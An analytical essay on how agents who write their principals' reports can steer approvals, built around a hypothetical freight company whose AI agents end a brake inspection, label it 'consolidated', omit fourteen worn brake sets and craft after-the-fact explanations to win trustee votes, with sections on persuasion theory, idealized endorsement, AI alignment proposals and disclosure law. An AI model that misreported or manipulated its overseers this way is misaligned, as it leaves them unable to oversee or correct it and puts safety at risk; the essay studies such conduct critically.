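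The agents don't have to follow the rule every time, either. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that follow the official rule only some of the time. In one of its examples, a firm reads a central bank's report before investing and can't tell whether the country's leader has dictated it. Suppose the freight agents override the rule in 10 per cent of cases, good or bad, and write "consolidated". That puts seven bad changes under the heading. If the rule then admits 23 more instead of 30, the heading still covers 30 good changes and 30 bad ones, and the trustees still approve all 60. This works unless the agents override the rule more than about 43 per cent of the time, because overrides alone would then put more than 30 of the 70 bad changes under the heading.

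A program that applies the same template every quarter comes fairly close to a commitment, much like a school's fixed grading policy, an example in *Bayesian Persuasion*. But the freight company's trustees have never seen a definition of "consolidated". If they took it to mean that a check had been a pure duplicate, the limit of 60 would no longer hold, because the agents could put all 100 changes under that heading and the trustees would approve them all.

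In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this ruling makes it more important who controls which evidence is created. The depot inspection was the freight company's investigation of its own brakes. Nobody has carried it out since March, so the depots are recording no new worn sets. The agents could now disclose everything the depots record about brakes, and the trustees would see no defects.

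### An explanation that fits

Even if the trustees get everything, including the fourteen worn sets and the drivers' messages, the agents can still tell them what these facts mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who influence a receiver only by proposing a "model" of facts she already knows, meaning an account of how likely those facts would be under each possible state of the world. The receiver compares this with her own account and adopts whichever makes the facts more probable, given her prior beliefs.

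In one example, an entrepreneur has started five companies. The first two failed and the last three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Suppose the investor believes, correctly, that the entrepreneur's chance of success has been the same all along. The estimate is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of companies plus two, which gives four-sevenths, or 57 per cent. The entrepreneur replies that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. The same formula now gives four-fifths, or 80 per cent.

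The investor has a reason to prefer the entrepreneur's account. The chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1.7 per cent if the success rate never changed and 8.3 per cent if it changed after the second company. The results are about five times as likely under the wrong account as under the true one because the entrepreneur chose when the supposed change happened after seeing them.

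The freight company's trustees must judge whether the depot inspection duplicated the supplier's check. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that it did, and again need 50 per cent to approve. They estimate that mechanics would have a 50 per cent chance of finding about fourteen worn sets if the inspection was needed, and a 20 per cent chance if it was a duplicate. The overall probability of the finding is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 41 per cent. Only 6 of those 41 points come from the possibility that the inspection was a duplicate, so the trustees' confidence that it was drops from 30 per cent to about 15, and they would refuse to approve.

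Before they vote, the reporting agent offers another reading. It says a duplicate inspection was bound to find about fourteen worn sets, because the depots see each truck before the supplier does. If the supplier had really been missing worn brakes, the depots would probably have found forty. On this reading, the finding is certain if the inspection was a duplicate and has a 20 per cent chance if it was needed, so its overall probability is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. This is slightly higher than 41 per cent, so the trustees adopt the agent's reading. The duplicate case contributes 30 of the 44 points, which puts the chance that the inspection was a duplicate at 68 per cent, and they approve.

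The agent's explanation may be wrong, but nothing in the record contradicts it. It is a claim about what mechanics would have found in circumstances that didn't arise. The agent may not know whether it is true, and the trustees would have trouble disproving it.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that such an explanation can't raise a receiver's confidence in any conclusion above her starting confidence divided by the probability of the facts on her own reading. The more probable an explanation makes the facts look, the less it can change her mind. Here the agent could raise the trustees' confidence to at most 30 divided by 41, or 73 per cent. If their own reading had made the fourteen worn sets more than 60 per cent likely, no explanation could have raised it to 50 per cent.

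Their example of a broker selling a mutual fund shows the limit. The customer thinks 20 per cent of such funds are good, and will invest if he thinks this one has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. The fund had high returns last year, which by his own interpretation had a 35 per cent chance of happening. The broker can raise his confidence to at most 57 per cent, which is enough for him to invest. If he had started out thinking only 10 per cent of funds were good, nothing the broker could say about last year's returns would persuade him.

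People are therefore hard to mislead about things they already understand. None of the three trustees has worked in freight, but one who had run a garage would have a firm idea of how many worn sets to expect, and the agent would have less room to mislead that trustee.

Giving the trustees more information doesn't necessarily help. Schwartzstein and Sunderam distinguish data that people will read in only one way from data open to interpretation. Persuasion fails when there is enough data of the first kind. But if there is enough open data, and the receiver will consider any interpretation of it, a persuader can lead the receiver to any conclusion that the unambiguous facts don't rule out. Many of the freight company's 200,000 quarterly entries, such as delays, costs and complaints, could have several causes. Letting the trustees read all of them would make it harder for the agents to omit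 things but easier for them to find a pattern that supported their case.

In its basic form, the theory makes the strong assumptions that receivers can't think of explanations themselves, judge an explanation only by how well it fits, and don't discount it because the persuader has an interest. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold qualitatively when receivers are more sceptical of interested persuaders.

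Experiments support part of the theory. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, found that explanations shifted people's beliefs, that their persuasiveness depended largely on how well they fit the facts, and that senders tailored them to the facts. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, gave participants accounts, some possibly wrong, of how one variable causes another. The accounts influenced decisions in ways that a rational theory doesn't predict, but responses varied a great deal because participants also built their own causal accounts of the data. One trustee might accept the agent's story about the depots while another asks why two drivers wrote in if the supplier was so thorough.

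The agents can deal with such differences by giving each trustee a different explanation. In another example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, a broker faces two customers who interpret past returns differently. One thinks 20 per cent of funds are good, and the other thinks 40 per cent are. The broker can persuade each of them separately, but no single message persuades both. Trustees who question the reporting agent privately are like customers the broker meets one at a time.

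Tailoring explanations used to take a person's time. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation a brain or machine needs to produce persuasive messages as a key factor in how hard persuasion is. AI agents that have the whole record could test many explanations against it before choosing one for each trustee.

A persuader may not need to know what evidence the receiver will see. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies persuaders who offer one or more interpretations before the evidence arrives and cannot control that evidence. Such interpretations could make even a trustee's own visit to a depot less useful as a check. If she has already accepted that depots always find about fourteen worn sets and that this is harmless, a fifteenth may not worry her.

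### What a ban on false statements achieves

Suppose the trustees forbid the agents to state anything false and can enforce the ban perfectly. The spring report would need few or no changes. The cost saving and the faster departures are real, and "consolidated" is accurate if it means that another check remains. The report could still leave out the worn brakes, because the ban covers only statements.

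The ban on false statements still helps, because trustees can infer something from a missing figure only if the agents cannot print a false one. It helps more when the trustees ask a specific question. If they ask whether the company holds a count of worn brakes, "no" would be a lie, so the agents can no longer make the company look like one that never counted. But the trustees have to think of the question first. The ban also has to cover what the company holds, not only what the reporting agent has received. Otherwise, an agent that never saw the mechanics' findings could truthfully answer that it had no count.

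Banning false statements does less about summaries. Publishing the definitions of the headings wouldn't reduce the 60 approvals, because the calculation already assumes that the trustees know how the agents use the headings. To reduce that number, the trustees would have to write the headings themselves, or require separate lines for checks that duplicated others and checks that simply ended.

Such a rule has the most trouble with explanations, because many of them make claims that nobody can test when the trustees vote. The agents have an advantage because they choose an explanation after they know the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention that experimental economists have begun to register hypotheses publicly before collecting data, for a similar reason. If the agents had stated the previous spring how many worn sets would show that the depot inspection was needed, they couldn't have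 decided afterwards that fourteen was the number to expect from a duplicate.

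## Does it help to ask what principals would endorse in ideal conditions?

A defender of the informed-endorsement standard could accept all of this and say that it misses the point. The standard concerns what the trustees would endorse if they knew everything, and they didn't know everything when they voted on the spring report. The agents can influence that vote, but not what three fully informed trustees would have thought about dropping the brake inspection. On this view, an approval produced by a slanted briefing doesn't count, so it doesn't undermine the standard.

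Full-information theories in philosophy define what is right, rational or good by what someone would approve of or want under ideal conditions. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right, roughly, if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no stake in the matter, stays calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later replaced the observer with an improved version of the person concerned. In 1979 Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. In 1986 Railton identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed" and made no mistakes in reasoning (quoted in Loeb 1995).

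The hypothetical version of the standard works as a definition, as its defenders claim. If informed trustees would have kept the inspection, the company broke the standard in March, whatever the trustees said later.

But somebody still has to find out what informed trustees would have said, and there are no informed trustees to ask. The actual trustees can try to imagine knowing more, but a trustee who has never heard of the fourteen worn sets won't imagine herself objecting to them. If she asks the reporting agent to predict her informed opinion, its answer is another briefing, this time about hypothetical trustees. That may be worse than the original report, since hypothetical trustees can't interrupt as real ones can. A faulty briefing doesn't change what the trustees would endorse if they were informed, but trustees with no other source of information still can't find out what that is.

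The philosopher David Enoch questioned why a definition should mention ideal conditions at all, using an example that Sobel (2009) discusses in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. People put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if the trustees' endorsement is what makes conduct faithful, it's unclear why anyone should improve the conditions in which they give it.

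Sobel answers that information gives people an accurate idea of the thing they are reacting to. In a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, the testers might cleanse her palate and vary the order of the flavours so that what she tasted earlier doesn't affect her reaction, even though her own liking is what makes a flavour her favourite. In the spring, the trustees reacted to the word "consolidated", and it isn't clear that they had any opinion about ending a safety check. Sobel's point is a good reason to care about hypothetical endorsement, but it depends on there being a definite answer to what the trustees would think once they understood.

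### Facts without a neutral presentation

Brandt gives the example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, and advises him to ask which job he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that facts have no neutral presentation. People take in a fact through particular words, pictures or sounds, and two equally vivid presentations can move the same person in different directions. The professor might study a table of salaries and house prices, watch a film of the coast, or listen to a colleague who moved there and came back. All three could be accurate, and being "fully informed" doesn't require one rather than another, so it may not settle which job he would prefer.

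This affects the trustees even if no agent has anything to hide. Suppose the depots carried out 9,000 brake inspections last year. An honest outsider could tell the trustees that about one inspection in 640 found worn brakes, or that each worn set cost about $22,000 to find. She could also show them a photograph of a pad worn to the metal and a map of the mountain road on that truck's route. Trustees who would drop the inspection after seeing the cost might keep it after seeing the photograph. Even if she showed them everything, she would still have to decide how many photographs to put beside the cost and what to show first.

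The order in which facts arrive can matter even to readers who make no mistakes, because learning can change what people want as well as what they believe. If it changed only their beliefs, ideal trustees would end up in the same place by any route, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the order. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices such as one between a secular life and a religious one, where each option would turn the chooser into someone who values different things. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves the eater's tastes unchanged. An informed adviser would have to change so much to fully appreciate two very different lives that she might have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that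 such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

Sobel attacked the full-information version of idealization in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, fifteen years before he defended idealization against Enoch. He asked how an informed self could learn what very different lives are like from the inside. If she lives them one after another, each life affects how she experiences the next, and her final ranking may depend on where she began. If instead she forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end, she has the verdicts of several different people and no obvious way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations the theory removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

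The order in which trustees learn things probably matters less for a vote on brake inspections than for a choice between lives, but it could still matter. One trustee might spend a week with a driver whose brakes had failed and then a week at a depot about to close because a competitor had taken its customers. Another might make the same visits in reverse order. Afterwards they could agree on every fact and still disagree about how many minutes of delay a safer truck is worth.

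Norlin suggests a more modest definition. Rosati's objections apply to an informed self who knows everything, but a theory could require her to know only what she is capable of knowing. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This would keep the informed trustees recognisable. But in the freight company, the agents largely decide which information is available. Now that the depot inspection has ended, the trustees could have all the available information about this summer's brakes and still know almost nothing about them.

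Rosati also doubts that an informed self has any authority over the actual person, who may not care about the same things. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends the theory against the related worry that it ties people to their present motives and ignores the kind of person they hope to become. He replies that their ideals are among their motives. If a trustee wants to live up to the founder's rule that no truck leaves unchecked, her informed self starts with that aim too.

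Railton's wording partly answers the worry about authority, because his informed self considers what the actual person should want in her situation, rather than simply imposing her own tastes. But *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues that what an informed self could reasonably want someone to want is limited by what she could reliably convey to them. Shemmer is writing about the good of a single person, but if the same holds for trustees, the briefing matters to the definition after all. A trustee who knew everything might think that ending the inspection was sensible and still want her uninformed self to vote against it, because that self couldn't tell a sensible cut from a reckless one when both appeared as "consolidated".

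### When ideal conditions mean "whatever it takes"

The philosopher Crispin Wright showed what is wrong with leaving the ideal conditions vague in his work on truth and judgment around 1990. Defenders of the hypothetical version may be tempted to do this so that no missing fact or awkward ordering counts against their view. Wright considered equations of the form "under ideal conditions, people would judge that something is so if and only if it is so". The corresponding claim here is that under ideal conditions the trustees would endorse the company's conduct if and only if the company is faithful.

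Wright requires a substantive description of the ideal conditions. If they are defined as "whatever it takes" for the trustees to judge correctly, the equation is true but empty. Similarly, the trustees would know the number of trucks in Peru under whatever conditions it takes to count them correctly, but this gives us no information about Peru. He also requires that people can tell whether the conditions hold without first settling the correct verdict.

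If the definition of ideal conditions is empty, the agents can use it to dismiss any objection. Suppose the trustees hear about the fourteen worn sets and demand the inspection back. The agents could answer that the trustees aren't fully informed, since they haven't studied how good the supplier's check is. If the trustees study it and still object, the agents could say that the trustees must have overlooked something else. If a trustee's disagreement always shows that her conditions weren't ideal, no actual trustee can show that the company has drifted. The AI city planner in Google DeepMind's hypothetical case reasons this way about residents' complaints.

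A substantive definition of ideal conditions for safety decisions might require that the trustees have two years of depot findings, the supplier's inspection dates, every written objection from a driver, and the reasons the agents recorded when they made the change. The trustees might also have to spend a day with a mechanic the agents didn't choose, and hear the cases for and against the change in an order decided by a coin toss. This list could be wrong. For example, it omits who owns the supplier, and the trustees might change their minds on learning that the garage had been sold. But someone could then point out the missing fact and add it to the list, which isn't possible when ideal conditions are defined as "whatever it takes", because that definition excludes nothing.

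The legal rule on consent falls somewhere between. Its disclosure standard is loosely worded, but a judge decides what it covers when a case reaches court. In the freight company, the agents decide that themselves every quarter. If Velleman is right, whoever writes the list must also make choices about presentation that no fact can settle. The trustees can at least keep those choices from the agents by making them themselves or giving them to an outsider.

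### Approval that the agents produced

An informed trustee is the actual trustee with knowledge added, so she still cares about the same things. After ten years of reports about departure times and savings, the trustees may have come to regard punctuality as the purpose of the company and brake defects as a distraction. They might then vote the same way even if they had all the facts. In that case, the agents would have influenced the hypothetical endorsement too, by shaping what the trustees care about.

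The British philosopher Bernard Williams dealt with a similar problem in politics. A government may point out that its subjects accept its rule and its reasons for ruling. According to what Williams called the critical theory principle, their acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the power it is supposed to justify. The freight company's agents can't coerce the trustees as a state can coerce its subjects. But they do have power, including the authority to spend up to a limit and control over the reports, and the trustees' approvals are the main justification for letting them keep it.

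*The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Raymond Geuss's study of the German social philosophers of the Frankfurt School, describes a related test of whether people would still hold a belief if they knew how they had come to hold it. Williams later proposed a similar test.

The trustees can apply these ideas to any approval the agents rely on. Someone first tells them how the approval came about, including who picked the sixty entries and by what rule, what the rule left out, how the wording changed between drafts, and how the trustees had reacted to earlier reports. The trustees then say whether they stand by their vote. If they would withdraw it, the agents can't cite it to justify keeping or extending their powers.

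The spring approval would probably fail the test. If the trustees learned that the agents left out the worn brakes because the autumn report, which listed them, had drawn awkward questions, they would have reason to withdraw their votes, even if they later decided that the inspection was a waste of money. Geuss recognized that people can reach a true belief by a bad route, and that it is a fallacy to call a belief false merely because of where it came from. Similarly, failing the test means that the trustees' vote doesn't support the decision, but the decision may still be sound on other grounds.

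Suppose that the trustees had once told the agents to report only accidents and costs above $50,000, and the worn brake sets fell outside that rule. If the trustees learned this, they might well withdraw their approval, so the approval fails Geuss's test. Williams's principle wouldn't exclude it, though, because the trustees' own rule kept the brakes out of the report. The trustees should rewrite the rule, but they have no particular reason to distrust the agents. An approval of a new fuel contract might pass both tests if the report gave the prices and the rejected bids, and nothing about how the report was drafted bothered anyone.

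Williams recognised that his principle is hard to apply because any report that a board reads has some effect on its vote, so it is unclear when power has "produced" acceptance. The trustees could reasonably say that the agents produced an approval if they would have obtained it whether or not their conduct deserved it. This connects the principle to the likelihood ratio, since an approval that would have come either way is not evidence that the conduct deserved it. It also explains why the honest report on the fuel contract doesn't fail merely because agents wrote it.

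The test is more practical than requiring full information. The trustees need to know only how a two-page report was written, not everything that matters about brakes, and an outsider with access to the drafts might establish that in a day or two. But the agents keep the drafts, and if the trustees ask the reporting agent how it chose the sixty entries, its answer becomes part of the briefing they are trying to test.

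Passing this test is also weaker evidence than failing it. Trustees who have come to see brake defects as clutter might hear that the agents left out fourteen of them and say they would have done the same. They would be using standards that the agents' reports had helped form to judge how their approval came about. It would help to include someone whose ideas about the company don't come from those reports, such as a retired mechanic or the founder's old partner.

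### When an AI system runs the reflection

Many AI alignment researchers favor a version of hypothetical endorsement in which AI systems pursue what people would want after learning and thinking more, partly because nobody can write down everything people want now. In these proposals, an AI system often does the reflecting or helps people do it, so it is in much the same position as the freight company's reporting agent.

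Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Under this proposal, a powerful AI system would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. If a man asks for box A because he wants the diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box B follows his volition better than giving him box A. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to do less where its extrapolations were uncertain or the wishes conflicted. This is a sensible response to Velleman and Rosati, because an answer that depends on the order of learning would show up as disagreement.

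The best defence of the proposal is that the AI system running this reflection doesn't have to persuade anyone. It predicts what people would want, and no real person reads a report that it could slant. If the prediction is accurate, the system's own preferences don't affect the answer. But this only helps people who already have a system they can trust to predict honestly. Yudkowsky intended the proposal for developers who know how to give an AI system a goal, a condition the trustees are nowhere near meeting, and he later cautioned against trying it with the first advanced system they build. He also considered letting a person inspect the outcome and veto it, but that person would be giving an actual endorsement and would need to be informed. Without a system they can trust, the trustees could hear that their extrapolated selves approve from a company that had drifted as well as from a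 faithful one.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, keeps a human judge closer to the process. In 2014 he described an agent that estimates how its overseer would rate each action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer's actual ratings help train the estimate, so a person who asks strange questions can still correct the system. But an agent that could mislead the overseer would have a reason to, and much of his later thinking concerns AI systems that protect people's reflection from other AI systems.

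Wei Dai raised a hard case with Christiano. An attacker has an AI system hold what looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics, perhaps over years, to lead the listener to a conclusion the attacker has chosen. The listener's AI system would have to tell this apart from an honest conversation. Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message should take about as much sophistication as writing one, so a defender as capable as the attacker should be able to see what conclusion a message is meant to produce.

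The freight company illustrates his argument. Suppose the trustees have their own assistant, which estimates a 30 per cent chance that they would endorse ending the inspection after long reflection. The reporting agent drafts several explanations and sends the one most likely to win the vote, and the trustees approve. If the assistant has the same information as the reporting agent, it can tell that this message would have won the vote whatever the trustees would conclude on reflection, so its estimate stays at 30 per cent. The reporting agent can't push the estimate in a direction it can predict, because the assistant could predict the push too and allow for it.

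The main weakness is that the assistant may see only the message the reporting agent sent, not the drafts it discarded, and so may be unable to tell a carefully chosen explanation from an ordinary one. Christiano thinks a series of such messages would expose the attacker, since the errors would consistently lean in the same direction. Dai worries that nobody may be able to recognise the errors if they are philosophical. This matters less for brakes, where a failure eventually becomes obvious, than for the question of how much risk the company should accept to keep its prices down. Dai also fears that if AI systems treat unexpected changes of mind as signs of manipulation, people will end up believing whatever the filters allow through.

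A major advantage of Christiano's proposal is that it needs no complete description of ideal reflection, only a defender that works for the listener and can match the attacker. He also suggests postponing the deepest moral questions until after the period of fastest technological change, and relying on carefully chosen information when people do take them up. Similarly, the trustees could let the agents argue about routes but refuse to settle the company's purpose or spending limits based on anything the agents had written. None of this works if the assistant and the reporting agent are the same system.

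In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that ideal reflection can provide an authority at all. He starts from the view that a person should value what an idealized version of them would value, and asks who decides what counts as idealizing. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, that wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't say whether this being has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

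He looks for a way to identify the right procedure. Facts alone don't determine which procedure is right, because they don't settle how to weigh one value against another. A person's present attitudes may conflict, or may favour a procedure that leads the person into error. Asking which procedure the idealized self would choose is circular, and nearly any procedure can pass that test, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might remember the brainwashing as a moment of insight. Likewise, if the freight company's agents guided the trustees through a month of reflection and the trustees emerged praising the guidance, their praise would prove very little.

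Carlsmith considers a test for manipulation much like the workable reading of Williams's principle. Under this test, a method of persuasion is suspect if it could have convinced someone of anything. He notes that the test isn't sufficient. People grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and nobody calls that brainwashing. Other influences work only because of their content. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call the change a corruption before reading the novel and a discovery afterwards.

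Carlsmith still sees some use for idealized selves. Different procedures might converge, and even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. He thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks, and it is just as hard to imagine an informed version of the trustees that would endorse forging brake certificates. We can therefore use the standard to condemn some conduct without a complete theory of reflection. Where the versions disagree, he treats them as advisers whom the actual person may follow or ignore. Even if every procedure led to the same self, that person could reject it.

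Carlsmith's view implies that an AI system managing people's reflection could only offer advice, though his essay isn't about such systems. This is the strongest point in his view for the trustees. If the agents reported that the trustees' wiser selves had approved the change, the trustees could answer that they themselves had not, and no further fact about those wiser selves would oblige them to give way. They could also ask for the reflection to start again with the drivers' letters on top. But they would still have to decide which advisers to trust, and if everything they know about the advisers comes from the agents, that decision could be slanted in the same way as their vote in the spring.

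## What happens when managers write the information their owners vote on?

American company law has long dealt with owners who must rely on what managers tell them. Shareholders of public companies elect directors, vote on executives' pay and approve mergers, and much of what they know about these matters comes from documents the companies wrote. Courts ask whether the managers left out something a reasonable shareholder would have considered important, which is easier to answer than what ideally informed shareholders would have wanted. Researchers have also measured how managers write when they know that owners will act on what they write.

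The two most important documents are the annual report and the proxy statement. The annual report contains the accounts and a section called management's discussion and analysis, in which managers explain the year's results and the risks ahead. The proxy statement sets out the questions shareholders will vote on and the board's recommendations. It is named after the proxy, the authority to cast someone else's vote, which shareholders grant because few of them attend meetings.

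### Which parts outsiders check

The main ban on misleading proxy statements is Rule 14a-9 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *False or misleading statements*, prohibits anyone from asking for shareholders' votes with a statement that is false or misleading about a material fact, or from omitting a material fact if the omission makes their other statements misleading. The ban also covers communications outside the proxy statement. According to *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C*, a guide by SEC staff, a takeover target can break the rule through public communications that promote the deal to the buyer's shareholders. SEC staff examine some proxy statements, but under the rule, their review is not a finding that a statement is accurate.

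This standard is stricter than the ban on false statements that the freight company's trustees might impose. If a reasonable trustee would take "checks consolidated" to mean that every truck still gets a brake check before a long run, the line would be misleading even if the agents could defend each word.

Congress increased managers' personal liability with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification was wilful.

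An officer who believed whatever the staff reported could honestly certify a misleading document, so the Act also makes officers responsible for procedures that bring important facts to their attention. If the freight company had to file a certificate, a trustee might sign it on the reporting agent's assurance, and the certificate would then add nothing to the agent's report.

The outside audit covers less than many readers assume.

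| Part | Who writes it | What an outside auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and notes | Management | Gives an opinion on whether they are fair in all material respects |
| Assessment of internal controls over financial reporting | Management | Gives a separate opinion at larger companies, none at many small ones |
| Management's discussion of results | Management | Reads it for conflicts with the accounts, but gives no opinion |
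| Proxy statement, including the history of a merger | Management and the board, with their lawyers | Gives no opinion on the narrative |
| Press release on earnings | Management | Gives no opinion |

Managers can therefore get a clean audit opinion for a year whose results they explained badly. An auditor of the freight company would confirm that the agents saved $310,000. The auditor would also check the discussion of results, where the word "consolidated" would appear, for conflicts with the accounts and find none.

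### The duty to summarize fairly

Much of the law on summaries comes from Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. In 2002 the state's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, ruled on the oil company Unocal's attempt to buy the shares of its subsidiary Pure Resources that it didn't already own. A committee of Pure's directors had hired two investment banks, whose work helped convince it that the offer was too low. Pure's board cited the banks when it advised shareholders to reject the offer, but left out the analysis behind their opinions.

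The court held that shareholders were entitled to a fair summary of the bankers' substantive work, including the main valuation methods, the key assumptions and the range of values. It reasoned that a banker's formal opinion gives shareholders little more than a conclusion and protective language. A shareholder who can see the assumptions can redo the estimate if she disagrees with one, but she can only decide whether to trust a bare conclusion.

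The court also objected to what shareholders were told about the committee's powers. The committee had asked for the full powers of the board, including the power to block Unocal's offer, and the board had refused. Shareholders learned only that the committee had requested "clarification" of its powers and that the board had "adopted clarifying resolutions". No reasonable reader could have known from this that the board had refused the request. The court found the summary inaccurate and materially misleading, and this was one of its reasons for halting the offer.

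The duty does not require full disclosure. In the 2007 CheckFree case, which the law firm Morris James describes in *Court of Chancery Explains Fair Summary Rules*, the same court held that shareholders need a summary of the bankers' work, not everything the bankers received. Delaware's judges worry that companies could otherwise bury shareholders in trivia. The freight agents could do the same to the trustees by sending them all 200,000 entries.

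### Five missing words

Under a rule that Delaware's Supreme Court set out in 2015, if a majority of disinterested shareholders approves a merger in a fully informed, uncoerced vote, judges usually defer to the directors and dismiss later claims for damages. The rule doesn't cover mergers that call for the court's strictest review, such as many in which a controlling owner buys out the other shareholders. Where the rule applies, it is close to an informed-endorsement standard, and the board has to prove that the vote was informed.

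In *Morrison v. Berry*, Justice Valihura (2018) explained for the Delaware Supreme Court why one board had failed to inform its shareholders fully. The private equity firm Apollo bought The Fresh Market, a grocery chain, in 2016 for $28.50 a share. The founder, Ray Berry, sat on the board. He and his son owned 9.8 per cent of the company and planned to exchange their shares for about a fifth of the company after the buyout, while the other shareholders took cash. If Berry favoured Apollo, rival bidders had less chance, and the other shareholders might get a lower price.

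At a meeting in October 2015, the directors asked Berry whether he had an agreement with Apollo, and he denied it. In November his lawyer told the company's lawyers by e-mail that Berry had agreed to join Apollo's deal if the company accepted it, "as he did in October". The company summarized this e-mail for shareholders but left out those five words. Shareholders therefore couldn't see that Berry had apparently misled his fellow directors, or that the directors had reason to know it.

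The summary also made Berry seem more open to other buyers than his e-mail did. Shareholders read that he would consider keeping a stake if another firm won. In the e-mail, this depended on his having confidence in that firm's ability to oversee the company, and he called Apollo "uniquely qualified". The company also left out the lawyer's warning that Berry would seriously consider selling his shares if the company stayed public. It told shareholders that the board had set up a committee because it "could" come under pressure from investors, although the directors had already discussed significant investor pressure, including a letter from one investor demanding urgent action.

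The company's account failed in how it selected, summarized and explained events, mostly through statements that had some basis in the record. Valihura held that once directors choose to describe events, they must describe them fully and fairly. Holders of 68.2 per cent of the shares had accepted Apollo's offer, but their acceptance no longer protected the directors. The ruling left the sale in place and let the lawsuit continue. Because the case was at an early stage, the court assumed the shareholder's allegations were true without finding that they were.

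The lower court had read the same documents, thought the facts adequately disclosed, and called the case an exemplary use of the rule. It also reasoned that shareholders who knew Berry might sell would have been no less likely to accept the offer. The Supreme Court held instead that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, even if it would not have changed her decision. Judges therefore don't have to decide how people would have voted with better information, the question that gave the trustees so much trouble. A trustee could say that she wanted to know about the fourteen worn sets without knowing how she would have voted.

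The shareholder, Elizabeth Morrison, became suspicious after reading the disclosures. Apollo's own filing described a call to the Berrys before its first offer as an attempt to confirm that they would take part, while the company had described it as a "courtesy call". When Morrison asked the company for its records, it refused, and the sale closed. She then obtained the minutes and the e-mail through a separate lawsuit. If she had not sued, the five words would probably have stayed in the company's files.

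### How managers write when nobody audits the words

Lawsuits show what went wrong at individual companies. To learn how common slanted writing is, researchers have compared thousands of filings with what later happened to the companies.

In 2008 the accounting researcher Feng Li measured how hard annual reports were to read, using more than 50,000 of them from 1994 onwards. His measure, the Fog index, adds the average number of words in a sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, and multiplies the total by 0.4. The result is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader would need, and the average report scored above 19. Companies with lower earnings wrote longer reports that were harder to read. Among profitable companies, profits lasted longer at those whose reports were easy to read.

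This fits the idea that managers hide bad news in difficult prose, but Robert Bloomfield, another accounting scholar, replied that bad news may just take more explaining. The index also counts familiar business words such as "company" and "operations" as hard, and it would not have flagged the freight company's spring report, which was short and clear. AI systems can write about bad results as fluently as good ones, so difficult writing may be an even weaker warning sign when they write the reports.

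Xuan Huang, Siew Hong Teoh and Yinglei Zhang (2014) studied the tone of press releases on annual earnings from 1997 to 2007. They used each company's performance, risk and complexity to predict how positive its release would be, and treated any extra optimism as a sign that managers had adjusted the tone. Companies with unusually positive releases had lower earnings and cash flows in later years. Their share prices rose when the releases came out and fell back over the next two quarters.

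The extra cheer followed the managers' interests, which suggests it wasn't just honest optimism. Releases were more positive when companies were about to issue shares or buy another firm, and more negative around grants of stock options, which are worth more to managers if the share price is low on the day of the grant. Investors took the cheerful releases as good news, but on average they were a mild bad sign.

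Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen (2020) compared the quarterly and annual reports of all American public companies from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports a year earlier. Managers mostly reuse last year's text, so an edit suggests something has happened. A portfolio that bought companies with few changes and bet against those with many earned up to 1.88 per cent a month more than its risk would explain. Changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests few investors had compared the two versions.

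The trustees could make this comparison without knowing anything about freight. They would only need to notice that the spring report left out the autumn report's list of worn brakes at each depot. But the method works on company filings because lawyers and habit keep the old wording in place. If AI agents wrote each report afresh, every sentence would change every quarter, and a missing list would be much harder to notice.

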